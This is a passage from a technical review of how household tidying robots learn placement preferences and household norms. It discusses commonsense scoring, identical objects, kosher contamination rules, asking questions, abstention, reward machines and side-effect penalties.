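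Adding up scores suits preferences better than norms, because enough convenience can outweigh breaking a rule. One kitchen participant's weights were 0.40 for convenience and 0.08 for common sense. Suppose that person has a rule against putting floor cloths in the left basin, and GPT-4's common-sense ratings somehow reflect it, with 0 for the left basin and 1 for the right. The cloth is in constant use. The left basin has a perfect accessibility score of 1, but a drying rack covers half of the right one and reduces its score to 0.5. The right basin then loses 0.40 × 0.5², or 0.10, for inconvenience, while the left loses 0.08 for breaking the rule. If everything else is equal, the program puts the cloth in the left basin.

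The participants' explanations suggest a better way to combine the considerations. Participants seldom mentioned common sense on its own, and Fashae and colleagues think it may act as a filter, with rules about safety or social norms excluding some placements and people choosing among the rest for other reasons. The program already filters out arrangements in which two objects overlap. A designer could add "no floor cloth in the left basin" to its exclusions, but couldn't learn from the questionnaire or the participants' arrangements that this household needs that rule.

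The semantic score has a related problem. It could record that floor cloths and lettuce clash, but it would then reward putting them as far apart as possible, so the living room would score higher as a place for the cloth than the basin next to the salad. The family cares which basin the cloth is in, and doesn't mind that the two basins are side by side.

### Are basic norms more standard across cultures?

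Fashae and colleagues defend the commonsense score by arguing that although aesthetic preferences may vary between cultures, many basic safety and social norms "are more standard". Their examples are putting heavy objects on stable surfaces, keeping utensils near where people use them and keeping cleaning chemicals away from food.

The researchers cite three sources for this claim: a paper on how context helps people and machines recognise objects, a Melbourne children's hospital's advice on preventing poisoning, and a model food code from the US government. None of these compares cultures. The study's own data can't be used to compare them either, because all participants had to be proficient in English and the researchers don't report their nationalities.

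The claim is still plausible for physical dangers. A heavy pot falls off a wobbly shelf in any country, and bleach is poisonous everywhere. This also fits the disease account of dirt. But people may know about a danger without arranging their cupboards accordingly. In one of the two kitchens that Fashae and colleagues describe in full, the participant put a bag of potatoes and a bottle of surface cleaner in the same lower cabinet. The participant may have imagined separate shelves, or taken less care because the kitchen was imaginary. The program moved the potatoes to a metal rack, which was counted as its only mistake.

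The claim is much weaker for social norms. In a kosher kitchen with one stove, the seemingly universal rule of keeping utensils near where people use them could put the meat spoons and milk spoons in the same jar. Rules about shoes, leftovers and washing bowls differ between the households described earlier. The commonsense score doesn't distinguish rules that prevent accidents from rules that a particular group follows, so a robot using it could be equally confident about both. The user can decide how much weight to give to what most people expect, but whose expectations count as typical depends on GPT-4.

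### This bowl, but not its identical twin

Some households have rules about individual objects, such as using one of two identical bowls for salad and the other for the cat. Whether a system could represent such a rule depends mainly on how it identifies objects. The table also covers a rule that depends on contact, such as keeping a spoon out of a drawer after it has touched meat.

| System | How it identifies an object | This bowl, not its twin | Not after touching meat |
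|---|---|---|---|
| **Collaborative filtering** (Abdo and colleagues) | By its kind, such as "coffee" | Only if each bowl has its own rows in the table | Only if "spoon that touched meat" is a separate kind |
| **NeatNet** (Kapelyukh and Johns) | By its name | Not if both are called "bowl" | Only if the spoon gets a new name |
| **TidyBot** (Wu and colleagues) | By typed words, then by the category its camera sees | In the written rule, but not by camera | In the written rule, but not by camera |
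| **ContextSortLM** (Ramachandruni and Chernova) | By its kind | Not if both are labelled "bowl" | Only if the label records the contact |
| **Four considerations** (Fashae and colleagues) | As an individual object | Yes, with separate values for each bowl | Only if something updates the spoon's values |

NeatNet has to predict the same position for any two objects with the same name, because its second network receives exactly the same information about both. Kapelyukh and Johns mention that each object could have its own code instead of a name, which would remove this limit. But the codes wouldn't help with new objects, because they wouldn't capture similarities such as that between a pen and a pencil.

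Collaborative filtering has a similar trade-off. The table can include separate rows for "left-hand bowl" and "right-hand bowl", but no other user has rated this family's bowls, so the system could only repeat what the family had told it. The formula with the four considerations can handle identical objects, since each can have its own preferred spot, as long as the robot can identify which bowl it is holding.

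Research has made progress on getting robots to fetch a person's own belongings from among similar-looking objects. Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, gave a robot about five photographs of someone's cup. The system finds every cup in view, matches each photograph to the cup it most resembles, and picks the cup with the most matches. It then tints that cup, perhaps red, in the robot's camera image and changes the instruction from "my cup" to "the red cup". This works if the cup has a pattern or a chip in the rim, but if two cups are identical, the photographs match both equally well.

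Other tests avoid the problem. In *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025), a simulated robot has to remember which object a user called theirs, but the alternatives always look different, such as a red cup beside a blue one. In *PersONAL* (2025), the system gets a written description of what belongs to whom. So although some of these systems could represent a rule about one of two identical objects, their tests don't show whether they could learn or apply it.

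A family could easily mark the identical bowls so that the robot can tell them apart. Abdo and colleagues stuck printed markers on objects so that their robot could recognise them, much as families who keep kosher put coloured tape on handles. A robot could also keep track of each bowl from the moment someone identified it, but it would lose track if someone washed both bowls while it was in another room.

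A robot may have the right information about an object and still not use it. In *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, GPT-4o completed 95.0% of tasks when the instructions included everything it needed. This fell to 85.1% when it had to recall one earlier episode, and to 63.9% when it had to combine two. The models tested were good at recalling what "my cup" meant but much worse at recalling routines, and they sometimes relied on common sense instead of what the user had told them. These models are now old, so the size of the drop may be out of date.

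### Not after it has touched meat

A tidying system can mistake a rule about what an object has touched for a rule about what kind of object it is. An example in TidyBot's instructions puts yoga pants and sports shorts in the laundry hamper, and a sweater and jeans on the bed. The example summarizes this as a rule that athletic clothes go in the hamper, but a more likely reason for putting them there is that someone has just exercised in them. A robot that followed the summary would put clean yoga pants in the hamper too.

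ContextSortLM could make a different mistake, treating a strict rule as a loose preference. Suppose a family keeps a spoon in the dairy drawer but sets it aside for a day whenever it touches meat. Across five arrangements, the spoon appears in the drawer four times and on a separate tray once. The system has no record of the contact with meat, so it may list both places as acceptable, which is sensible for peanut butter but misses one of the strictest rules in this house.

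Ramachandruni and Chernova want future versions to ignore odd placements, such as a coffee mug that someone left in the fridge. That would make the system more reliable with careless users, but it could also discard the day the spoon was on the tray. The system could lose rules for rare occasions in the same way. A family that uses its Passover dishes for about a week a year will provide few examples of where they go, and those examples will look like exceptions to the everyday arrangement.

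Language can express all of these rules. A family could type that a dairy spoon stays out of the drawer after touching meat, and a language model could probably apply this to a list that included "spoon that stirred the beef stew". The household memory in *RobotAgentBench* includes a rule that depends on the occasion: Emma needs her wallet and power bank when she works away from home. But the robot receives that rule in writing and doesn't have to infer it from what Emma packs.

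To learn a contact rule from examples, a robot would need to see the same object put in different places after different contacts, and it would need a record of those contacts. If any of ten kinds of contact might matter, and each has its effect independently of the others, 11 well-chosen examples would be enough, one with the clean spoon and one after each kind of contact. If the effects depend on combinations of contacts, there are again far too many cases for a family to demonstrate. A written rule such as "anything that touches meat stays out of the dairy drawer" would replace most of these demonstrations, as long as the robot noticed the contact.

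None of the tests used with these five systems required a contact rule, so their scores don't show whether a better record would be enough to learn one. A suitable test could be small. The robot would see two identical spoons, watch someone stir a beef stew with one and wash both, and then be asked to put them away.

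## Watching, asking and leaving things alone

A robot that watches someone stir a stew can learn what the spoon has touched, which a photograph of the cutlery drawer wouldn't show. Watching also reveals who moved an object, when they moved it and which nearer places they passed. But people do many things that a robot shouldn't copy, and a rule may not show in anyone's behavior for months. A robot can fill some of these gaps by asking. If it's still unclear where an object belongs, the robot can leave it alone.

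### Following a coffee can across the house

*ECHO* (Sun, Achey and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a system can predict where someone is taking an object before they put it down. In each of its 3,805 simulated episodes, an animated person carries one of 198 objects through a scan of a real building. The system receives a scan of the floor, three short clips of the walk and one sentence about the person's routine, and has to pick the surface where the object will end up.

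In one episode, a man carries a coffee can out of the living room. According to the accompanying sentence, he made a second pot while answering emails and spooned the coffee from a can beside his keyboard. The correct answer is the desk in the bedroom.

The table shows how often the system was right in 400 test episodes, depending on the information it had. "Early" and "late" refer to how far the person had walked. The researchers gave the system a correct list of all the surfaces on the floor.

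| What the system knew | Right room, early | Right room, late | Exact surface, early | Exact surface, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object's name** | 20.0% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| **Routine** | 59.2% | 58.7% | 11.3% | 11.1% |
| **Movement** | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| **Movement and routine** | 65.0% | 77.4% | 12.7% | 18.9% |
| **All three** | 62.7% | 75.5% | 13.5% | 23.4% |

The object's name helped little on its own, partly because the researchers sent each object to several destinations, including unusual ones. Movement became more useful as the person got closer. Even with all three kinds of information, the system identified the exact surface less than a quarter of the time. Excluding objects left on the floor, 52% of the destinations had another surface of the same kind in the same room. A robot would have the same difficulty telling which of two basins someone is carrying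 a cloth towards.

The results were much worse when the system had to find the surfaces with its own cameras. With movement and routine, its late accuracy for the exact surface fell from 18.9% to 4.7%. It tracked the person well, but it often missed a surface or gave it the wrong label.

The test also makes routines easier to use than they would be in a home. Software chose each destination, and then language models and three human annotators wrote a sentence to fit it. About 37% of the sentences mention the room or surface outright. A robot in a home would have to discover the routine itself, so the results show how much knowing it would help but not whether a robot could learn it.

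People also don't always take an object to the place where it belongs. Sun and colleagues present their task as a way to find out where things belong, but the coffee can may be on the desk only for the morning. A tidying robot that learned from this episode might leave the can there, or carry it back to the desk from the kitchen cupboard. To avoid this, the robot would have to keep watching until the man had finished his coffee and put the can away.

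### Objects with a fixed place

Learning a routine takes time, so a robot would benefit from knowing which objects are worth the effort. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this question for robots that look for missing things. They asked 200 adults where they keep 15 common objects and how fixed each object's place is, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets had the most fixed places. Phones, water bottles and notebooks had the least fixed, and mugs, keys and rags were among those in between.

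Their system makes two guesses about which room an object is in. One uses only what people in general do, and the other also uses the resident's answers to a personality questionnaire. It then combines them:

P(room) = α · P(room | this personality) + (1 − α) · P(room | people in general)

The weight α depends on the object's average rating. It is 1 for ratings of 3.8 or less and 0 for ratings of 4.3 or more. Between those ratings it falls linearly, so an object rated 4.0 gets a weight of 0.6.

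Adding personality raised the share of rooms predicted correctly from 47.8% to 61.0% for the least fixed objects, but made almost no difference for the most fixed ones. However, the system was predicting simulated moves, which a language model had generated partly from personality scores, so it isn't surprising that personality helped.

People also compared the two kinds of guess without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they chose the personality-based guess 36.3% of the time for the least fixed objects and 28.4% for the most fixed. Personalising helped more with the least fixed objects, but people still preferred the general guess for both groups.

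These ratings show whether one person always keeps an object in the same place, but a tidying robot also needs to know whether different households use different places. This hardly matters for toothbrushes, since most people keep theirs in the bathroom. But a kosher family may always keep its milk pan in a cupboard that other households wouldn't choose. If people generally gave pans a rating of 5, the system would ignore the individual and guess the place where most people keep pans. Li and colleagues acknowledge that culture and the make-up of a household may also matter, but their system includes neither.

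### When the resident reacts

People respond when a robot that has been watching them starts acting on its predictions. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, tested two earlier systems that learn a household's routines and then move objects before anyone asks. Previous tests had compared the systems' moves with fixed records of simulated residents, whose behaviour did not change in response to the robot. On those records, both systems scored above 0.6 out of 1 on a measure that penalises wrong and missed moves.

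Patel and Chernova then had a language model play the resident, who could accept a move, undo it or take the object somewhere else. The scores fell to 0.216 and 0.002. The second system caused about 1.6 extra moves for every move in the resident's normal day.

The result depends heavily on how the simulated resident behaves. With a simpler resident that never returned objects just to undo the robot's work, the same two systems saved 17% and 20% of the resident's moves. It is unclear which simulated resident behaves more like a real person.

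Patel and Chernova's system, GAP, tracks which placements the resident builds on and which they undo. It saved 17.7% of moves with the language-model resident, compared with 44.4% for a robot that knew the future. The rejected placements were also useful training data. A robot trained only on placements that residents accepted saved 14.3 percentage points less, probably because the remaining data no longer resembled a home where robots make mistakes.

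When a resident moves back something a robot has put away, the correction can help the robot tell a habit from a norm in a way that a month of washing-up without mistakes can't. The correction is still ambiguous, since the resident may have objected only to the timing, and the robot gets it only after putting something in the wrong place.

### Choosing a question

Asking is safer, but a robot can't ask about everything. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, built a system for stocking fridges that chooses yes-or-no questions by how much it expects to learn from the answer. The user first shows it two examples. A language model then writes several rules that would explain both, and the system treats these as equally likely. It scores each possible question as follows:

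information gain = H(now) − [P(yes) · H(after yes) + P(no) · H(after no)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely rules have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a single certain rule has none.

Suppose a robot has seen two grey floor cloths go into the right basin. Four rules would explain this. The right basin could be for cloths, for grey things, for anything that has touched the floor, or for everything except food. If the robot asks whether the colour matters, a "no" still leaves three rules, and the expected information gain is 0.81 bits.

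The robot would do better to ask whether a clean white tea towel would also go in the right basin. Two of the rules imply yes and two imply no, so the answer provides 1 bit of information. Asking about a clean grey saucepan would then settle which of the remaining two rules is right. Two "no" answers would show that the right basin is for things that have touched the floor. A robot can therefore learn a rule about contact from two short questions, provided it has already thought of that rule.

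APRICOT stops asking when it has a plan that should do almost as well as the best one, allowing for every rule it still considers likely. If those rules differ only on saucepans and there are no saucepans to put away, it doesn't ask about them. This saves the user time, but leaves the question open until one needs putting away.

APRICOT found a rule equivalent to the user's in 58% of 100 simulated cases, asking an average of 2.15 questions per case. A language model that asked no questions did so in 35% of cases. One that chose its own questions did so in 39%, but asked more than three times as many as APRICOT. The user in these tests was another language model, which had access to its own rule and could always answer, so APRICOT might need to ask real people more questions.

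The method also assumes that one of the candidate rules is right, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. If nobody had thought of the rule about touching the floor, the two "no" answers would contradict all three remaining rules. The system would still divide all the probability among them and might conclude that the family sorts its washing by colour.

In September 2026, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, described a system that also considers what the person is doing. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. The system picks an object in view and looks up household tasks that involve it. A language model then lists personal facts that could change how the robot does those tasks. For each fact, it has to imagine two possible answers and explain how the robot would act differently. The system drops anything it already knows and gives each remaining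 question two scores from 0 to 2:

value = relevance to the current activity × usefulness for later tasks

If someone is drinking from a cup, asking what they usually drink from it could score 2 × 2 = 4. The system asks the question with the highest score, or none if every score is zero. Because it multiplies the two scores, a question unrelated to what the person is doing gets zero and is never asked, however useful the answer might be. The system would ask about the two basins only when they seemed relevant, such as when someone was rinsing lettuce.

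In its trial, EgoAsk could ask up to three questions per object. At that rate, the 2,260 possessions that researchers counted in three rooms of one Californian home could lead to 6,780 questions. A robot would have to ask about groups of objects or do without most of the answers.

### Rules that people don't think to mention

Eighteen people tried EgoAsk in a mock home, where they put away sets of five everyday objects as if they lived there. In one round, they told the robot whatever they thought it needed to know. In the others, the robot asked them questions, either after they finished tidying or while they tidied. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more trouble.

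| | No questions | Questions afterwards | Questions during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working out what the robot still needed to know** | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| **Having to recall what they had been doing** | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| **Interruptions** | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| **Overall workload** | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Questions made it easier for people to know what to teach but didn't reduce the overall workload. The differences in interruption could be due to chance. Eleven of the 18 people liked answering questions during tidying best.

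One participant said they wouldn't have thought to explain what a laptop was for or where they usually kept it. Another couldn't tell whether the topics the robot hadn't raised were unimportant or whether it had missed them. Hu and colleagues did not measure how much of what the robot learned was correct.

People may be especially likely to leave out norms when they answer a robot's questions. A family that has kept its basins separate for 20 years has little reason to think about the rule, because its members seldom see anyone break it. If a robot asks where the floor cloth goes, someone might answer "in the sink" without saying which basin, which is true but doesn't help.

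Companies that make smart-home devices have a similar problem. Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026), in *From Rights to Rites*, interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who worked on Amazon, Google and Microsoft products, mainly for India and the UK. They found that users' unspoken expectations often became clear only when a device violated them. Some users complained, and others stopped using the device. The researchers didn't interview any residents, so these are the views of people who make the devices.

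A robot could ask about a possible mistake before making it. Asking "Would it matter if I put this in the left basin?" might remind the family of a rule they forgot to mention, and their answer might show how much they care about it. But the robot can only think to ask if it already suspects that the basins have different uses.

### Leaving an object unplaced

Many tidying tests require the robot to put away every object it is given. In June 2026, Collin and Ayub published APOLLO, a system that can also decide not to place an object, which researchers call abstention. APOLLO first trains a small model from scratch for one person in one room, using five earlier arrangements. The model represents each object and surface as a list of 32 numbers.

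To score a surface, the model adds the surface's own list, the average list of the objects already on it, and a weighted summary of the whole room. The better an object's list matches the total, the higher the probability the model assigns to that surface. The model also compares the real surfaces with an extra option, "unplaced."

APOLLO then compares the probabilities of the two most likely options. If they are too close (less than 5 percentage points apart in the researchers' new test), it asks a language model to decide. For example, it would do this if the shelf had a probability of 41% and "unplaced" had 38%.

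The test rooms are artificial. A language model described the ten organising styles, drawing on earlier studies of people. The styles include an "exclusionist" who leaves out most objects, a lover of clutter who displays nearly everything, and someone who can reach only low and middle surfaces. A language model then played three imaginary users of each style and arranged 150 rooms for them. No people checked whether the arrangements were realistic.

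The table shows accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the ten styles. The researchers compared APOLLO with ContextSortLM, which relies on a language model for every object.

| System | Objects that should go somewhere | Objects that should stay out | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ContextSortLM** | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| **Small model alone** | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| **APOLLO** | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

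The small model was better at leaving things out, and the language model was better at putting them in the right place. Combining them barely improved the overall score, although APOLLO had to query the language model for 57% of the objects. In the most complicated rooms, it left out only 38% of the objects that should have stayed out.

All of these scores are low. On average across the styles, about 30% of the objects should have stayed out, so a robot that never moved anything would probably have beaten ContextSortLM. The researchers removed many of the unplaced objects to balance the test, so the 30% doesn't show how often real people leave things out.

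Collin and Ayub also tested scenes in which they had put one of five objects, or two of ten, on the wrong surface before the system started. These mistakes had little effect on APOLLO, whose score fell from 0.327 to 0.324 with one mistake and from 0.359 to 0.354 with two. ContextSortLM's score rose slightly with one mistake, probably by chance, and fell from 0.243 to 0.229 with two.

So a few misplaced objects don't seem to confuse APOLLO much about where to put the others. But the researchers didn't ask the systems to find or fix the mistakes, which is much of what a tidying robot has to do. They also didn't add mistakes to the five earlier arrangements, whereas the records a robot would collect in a busy household would include some misplaced objects.

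When APOLLO leaves an object unplaced, it predicts that this person wouldn't put the object anywhere in the room. A robot might also leave an object alone because it isn't sure where the object goes or doesn't have permission to touch it. When APOLLO is unsure, it queries a language model instead of asking the resident. The language model's only information about the home comes from the same arrangements, so APOLLO could end up putting a floor cloth where most kitchens keep one.

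APOLLO also requires the same gap for every object, even though some mistakes matter far more than others. Suppose that a correct placement earns 1 point, a wrong one loses C points and leaving the object alone earns 0. The robot should act only if its probability of being right is greater than C ÷ (1 + C). It needs to be more than 50% sure if putting a mug on the wrong shelf loses 1 point, and more than 98% sure if putting a floor cloth in the salad basin loses 49.

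### Telling a robot what to put first

Privacy is another reason to leave an object alone, and some of the models that could control household robots give it little weight. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models on 8,707 AI-generated household scenes. In one, a robot is clearing a storage area and sorting things for donation or disposal when a woman stops to look through a box of keepsakes. Each scene came with about seven possible actions, each prioritising a different value, such as safety, efficiency or privacy. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy.

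The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models usually chose a suitable action when the instruction matched what they would have done anyway. When it didn't, they chose correctly only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. They often chose wrongly even when they could identify the value behind each action. A household robot told to respect a lodger's privacy might therefore still file the lodger's letters.

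This may be fairly easy to improve. After further training on similar scenes, one small model went from 18% to 78% when the instruction conflicted with its original choice. The ten models were small, so larger ones may follow such instructions better. Han and colleagues based the characters on survey respondents from 64 countries, but language models wrote the scenes and imagined how the characters would react, so the results don't show what people in those countries would want a robot to do.

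### Two residents and one set of keys

Instructions are harder to follow when two residents give different ones. EgoAsk records whom each answer is about, so it can learn that one person uses a cup only for water without assuming that everyone does. This doesn't settle where to put an object that two people share.

Suppose Ruth and Sam share one set of car keys. Ruth wants them on the hook by the front door so she can grab them on her way out. Sam worries about burglars and wants them in a bedroom drawer. The robot asks each of them to compare every pair of four possible places, then combines the answers without recording who gave them.

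Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed such cases in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who answered or what day it was. A standard system learns one score for each option from the comparisons. The researchers proved that, with enough data, these scores rank the options by their Borda count, a measure from a well-known voting rule. In the table, a place's Borda count is its average chance of beating each of the other three.

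| Place | Ruth's ranking | Sam's ranking | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hook by the front door** | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| **Bedroom drawer** | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **Kitchen counter** | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| **Hall table** | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |

The robot puts the keys on the kitchen counter, which satisfies neither Ruth nor Sam. Ruth has to go back to the kitchen for the keys, and Sam can see them through the window. More answers won't help, because the robot has already learned the combined ranking perfectly.

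The comparisons don't show how much Ruth and Sam care. Suppose each gives their first choice 10 out of 10, the counter 2, the hall table 1 and their last choice 0. The hook and the drawer would then average 5 each and the counter only 2. Choosing the hook or the drawer would at least satisfy one of them.

The counter also wins only because the robot asked about the hall table, which neither of them wants. Without that option, the other three places would tie. Ruth could make all four places tie by falsely saying she prefers the hall table to the counter. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can have a reason to misreport their preferences to systems like this.

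Their partial remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. The hook and the drawer would then each have both high and low scores, a sign that the robot was missing something. In their experiments with chatbots, this approach detected that the training data combined two goals, being helpful and avoiding harm. A cautious chatbot could then avoid answers that did well on one goal but badly on the other. But caution won't solve the problem with the keys, because a robot that tried to avoid the worst outcome for either resident would still choose the counter.

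The robot might do better to ask Ruth and Sam why they want the keys in different places. If Sam's only worry is burglars at night and Ruth drives only during the day, the keys could hang on the hook until bedtime and then go in the drawer. To follow this rule, the robot would have to keep track of the time as well as the place.

Sometimes no arrangement will suit everyone. Giving each resident an equal say may not be neutral. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that homes have their own norms of hierarchy and respect, and often unequal relationships of age, gender and dependency. The person who decides where shared things go may be the oldest in one family and whoever does the housework in another. A robot can't infer who should decide just from whose preferences usually win, because the others may have given up arguing. If Ruth and Sam can't agree, the robot could leave the keys wherever it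 finds them, but that would favour whoever used the car last.

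## What happens when a robot acts on the wrong rule

A robot can avoid misplacing things by never moving them, but then it can't tidy. When it does move things, it can contaminate them without changing how they look, mistake places it chose for places the family chose, and stop following rules that seem to have no purpose. Most of the evidence about these failures comes from simulations.

### One sponge and two sets of bowls

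Suppose a family has six white bowls for meat and six identical ones for milk. A sponge that has touched one set must not touch the other, and if it does, someone has to boil the bowl before anyone uses it. A robot washes all 12 bowls with one new sponge, starting with a meat bowl and alternating between the sets. The sponge carries traces of meat to the second bowl, and traces of both meat and milk to every bowl after that. The robot puts each bowl on its proper shelf, but the family would have to boil 11 of the 12 before using them.

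If the robot's reward function gives a point for each clean bowl on its proper shelf, the robot scores 12 whether it uses one sponge or two. Changing the weights won't help, because the visible features are the same in both cases. Meanwhile, the contamination spreads when a bowl touches a spoon at dinner and the spoon goes back in the drawer. By the time somebody notices which sponge the robot uses, the family may not know which dishes and utensils need boiling.

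A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and the robot's next action, and non-Markovian if it also depends on what happened earlier. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) argues that in practice most tasks may be non-Markovian. Researchers often handle such tasks with a reward machine, which moves between a fixed number of internal states as events happen and gives a reward that depends on its state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again, so that ordinary learning methods work.

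For the bowls, the robot can track one of four states per object instead of remembering every meal: since its last boiling, the object has touched traces of meat, milk, both or neither. The sponge moves from "neither" to "meat" when it touches the first bowl and to "both" when it touches the second. The robot loses points whenever a bowl enters "both". Boiling an object returns it to "neither".

According to *Reward Machines* (2020), such a machine can express a rule only if the rule depends on history in ways that a finite set of regular expressions, a notation for patterns in sequences, can distinguish. That still covers a lot of housework. Even the 24-hour wait in the kosher rule for spoons would fit, since the machine can count hours up to 24.

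Storing the record is easy too. Twelve bowls, two sponges and the robot's two grippers have 4¹⁶ possible combinations of states, or about 4.3 billion, but the robot needs only 16 labels and can update them one contact at a time. Seeing every contact is difficult. If 200 contacts matter in a day and the robot correctly records 99% of them, it has only a 13% chance of an error-free day. If a child rinses a milk bowl with the meat sponge while the robot is upstairs, the robot's labels could be wrong for weeks.

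*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), one of two recent benchmarks that test robots on contamination, uses automata to monitor robots in simulated kitchens. One of its rules forbids a robot that has touched raw food to touch clean things until it has sanitised. The study found that robots could complete a task while breaking safety rules, and that robots that completed more tasks weren't necessarily safer. The rules refer to properties such as "raw", so they apply automatically to new foods. But the benchmark assigns these properties to categories of object, which wouldn't be enough to tell two identical bowls apart.

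*HygieneRoboBench* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers longer chains of contact. In one example, a contaminated tray touches the robot's left gripper, which then picks up a spoon. Washing both grippers doesn't clean the spoon, so when the spoon unexpectedly touches the right gripper, the robot has to clean that gripper again before handling fruit. The benchmark has 624 such problems. Some come in pairs that look identical but have different contact histories, so the most efficient safe plan is different for each. A robot could stay safe in both by washing more than necessary, but that uses up time and supplies, which the benchmark limits.

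Their own planner replays the list of contacts to work out what is contaminated, then searches for the best plan. It resolved 94.4% of the problems safely. This is good evidence that a planner can reason about contamination if it has a complete record and the correct rules, both of which the benchmark supplied. The rules came from hygiene research, so they wouldn't cover a family's refusal to use a perfectly clean bowl.

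A family could make tracking easier by giving each set its own colour of sponge and telling the robot to put aside any bowl whose history it no longer knows. The robot might learn the rule itself by asking people to compare histories instead of finished rooms. For example, it could ask whether washing a milk bowl with the meat sponge is worse than leaving it dirty. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) presents a method for learning reward machines from such comparisons.

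### Changes that look reversible

Some researchers have tried to make robots careful without teaching them any household rules. They subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β · d

Here d measures how much the robot has changed its surroundings compared with some baseline, and β sets how much that matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, calculate d from the situations that the robot could still bring about:

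d = the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the robot can get from state x to state s and 0 if it can't. After breaking a vase, the robot can't reach any state in which the vase is intact, so the penalty is large. The penalty is larger for pushing a box into a corner than for pushing it aside, because the robot can't get the box out of the corner.

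A robot's mistakes can depend on the baseline it compares the room with. If the baseline is how the room started, the robot may take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is how the room would have been had the robot done nothing, the robot may rescue a vase from the belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back to fall off the end. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment and also counting delayed effects.

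Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. It measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue other goals:

penalty = the sum, over all the other goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The other goals can be random. In simple grid worlds, as few as five were enough to discourage side effects, because a broken vase gets in the way of many goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the method requires working out the best behaviour for each of these goals, provides no principled way to set the strength of the penalty, and gives no guarantee about how often the robot will cause harm.

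Neither penalty is likely to stop a robot from putting a floor cloth in the salad basin. Suppose the robot's description of the kitchen records only whether the cloth is on the rim, in the left basin or in the right one. The robot can move the cloth freely between the three, so every R is 1 before and after the mistake, and d is 0. A version of R that falls with the number of steps would add a small penalty for moving the cloth, but not for the contamination. The attainable utility penalty wouldn't account for the contamination either, because the robot can pursue any goal about the cloth's visible position almost as well as before.

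With the do-nothing baseline and a penalty for extra steps, the robot would even have a reason to hang the cloth back on the rim, removing the only sign that anything had happened. These predictions come from the formulas and are untested, since the vases, boxes and sushi in the test rooms don't pass on contamination.

Adding contact to the description fixes the calculation by giving it five possible states. If the left basin is clean, the cloth can be on the rim or in the right basin. If the left basin is contaminated, the cloth can be in either of those places or in the left basin. At first the robot can reach all five states. Once the cloth has been in the left basin, a robot that can't boil a kettle can reach only three, so d is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. If the robot can boil a kettle and the family accepts that as a remedy, d goes back to 0.

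But the designers can't simply record every contact. The first time the robot correctly puts a floor cloth in the right basin, "The right basin has never held a floor cloth" also becomes permanently false, so the robot would lose points for that too. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that such penalties still need some notion of which changes are bad, and that too detailed a description can stop a robot from acting at all. Someone would have to tell the robot which contacts matter in this kitchen, which means supplying most of the household rule that the penalty was meant to replace.

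More recent robotics tests also focus on physical changes. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) covers five types of irreversible mistake, including dropping an object off a table, spreading loose grains too far and taping up a box before filling it. Contamination isn't one of them. In some of the tasks in *LEAF* (2026), a robot that knocks something out of place must return it to its exact position and angle. That skill is useful, but even if a robot put the floor cloth back perfectly, the family would still have to scald the basin.

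### Learning from its own placements

A robot that tidies every evening will soon have arranged much of the home. If it then learns the family's preferences from where things are, it may mistake its own choices for theirs.

Suppose a family usually keeps a mug on the right-hand shelf. In the robot's first three days, people happen to put the mug on the left twice and on the right once, so the robot chooses the left. Over the next 30 evenings, the robot puts the mug away 27 times, always on the left, and the family does it three times, always on the right.

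| Placements counted | Left shelf | Right shelf | Share on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The family's only** | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| **Everyone's, including the robot's** | 29 | 4 | 88% |

The error is worse if the robot treats each placement as independent evidence. Suppose it starts with two equally likely possibilities: the family uses the left shelf four times out of five, or the right shelf four times out of five. Each placement multiplies the odds in favour of the shelf used by 4. The family's own placements favour the right shelf by 16 to 1. With the robot's placements included, the odds favour the left shelf by 4²⁵ to 1, more than a quadrillion to one. Every further month adds about 27 placements on the left and three on the right, so more data makes the robot more confident in the wrong shelf.

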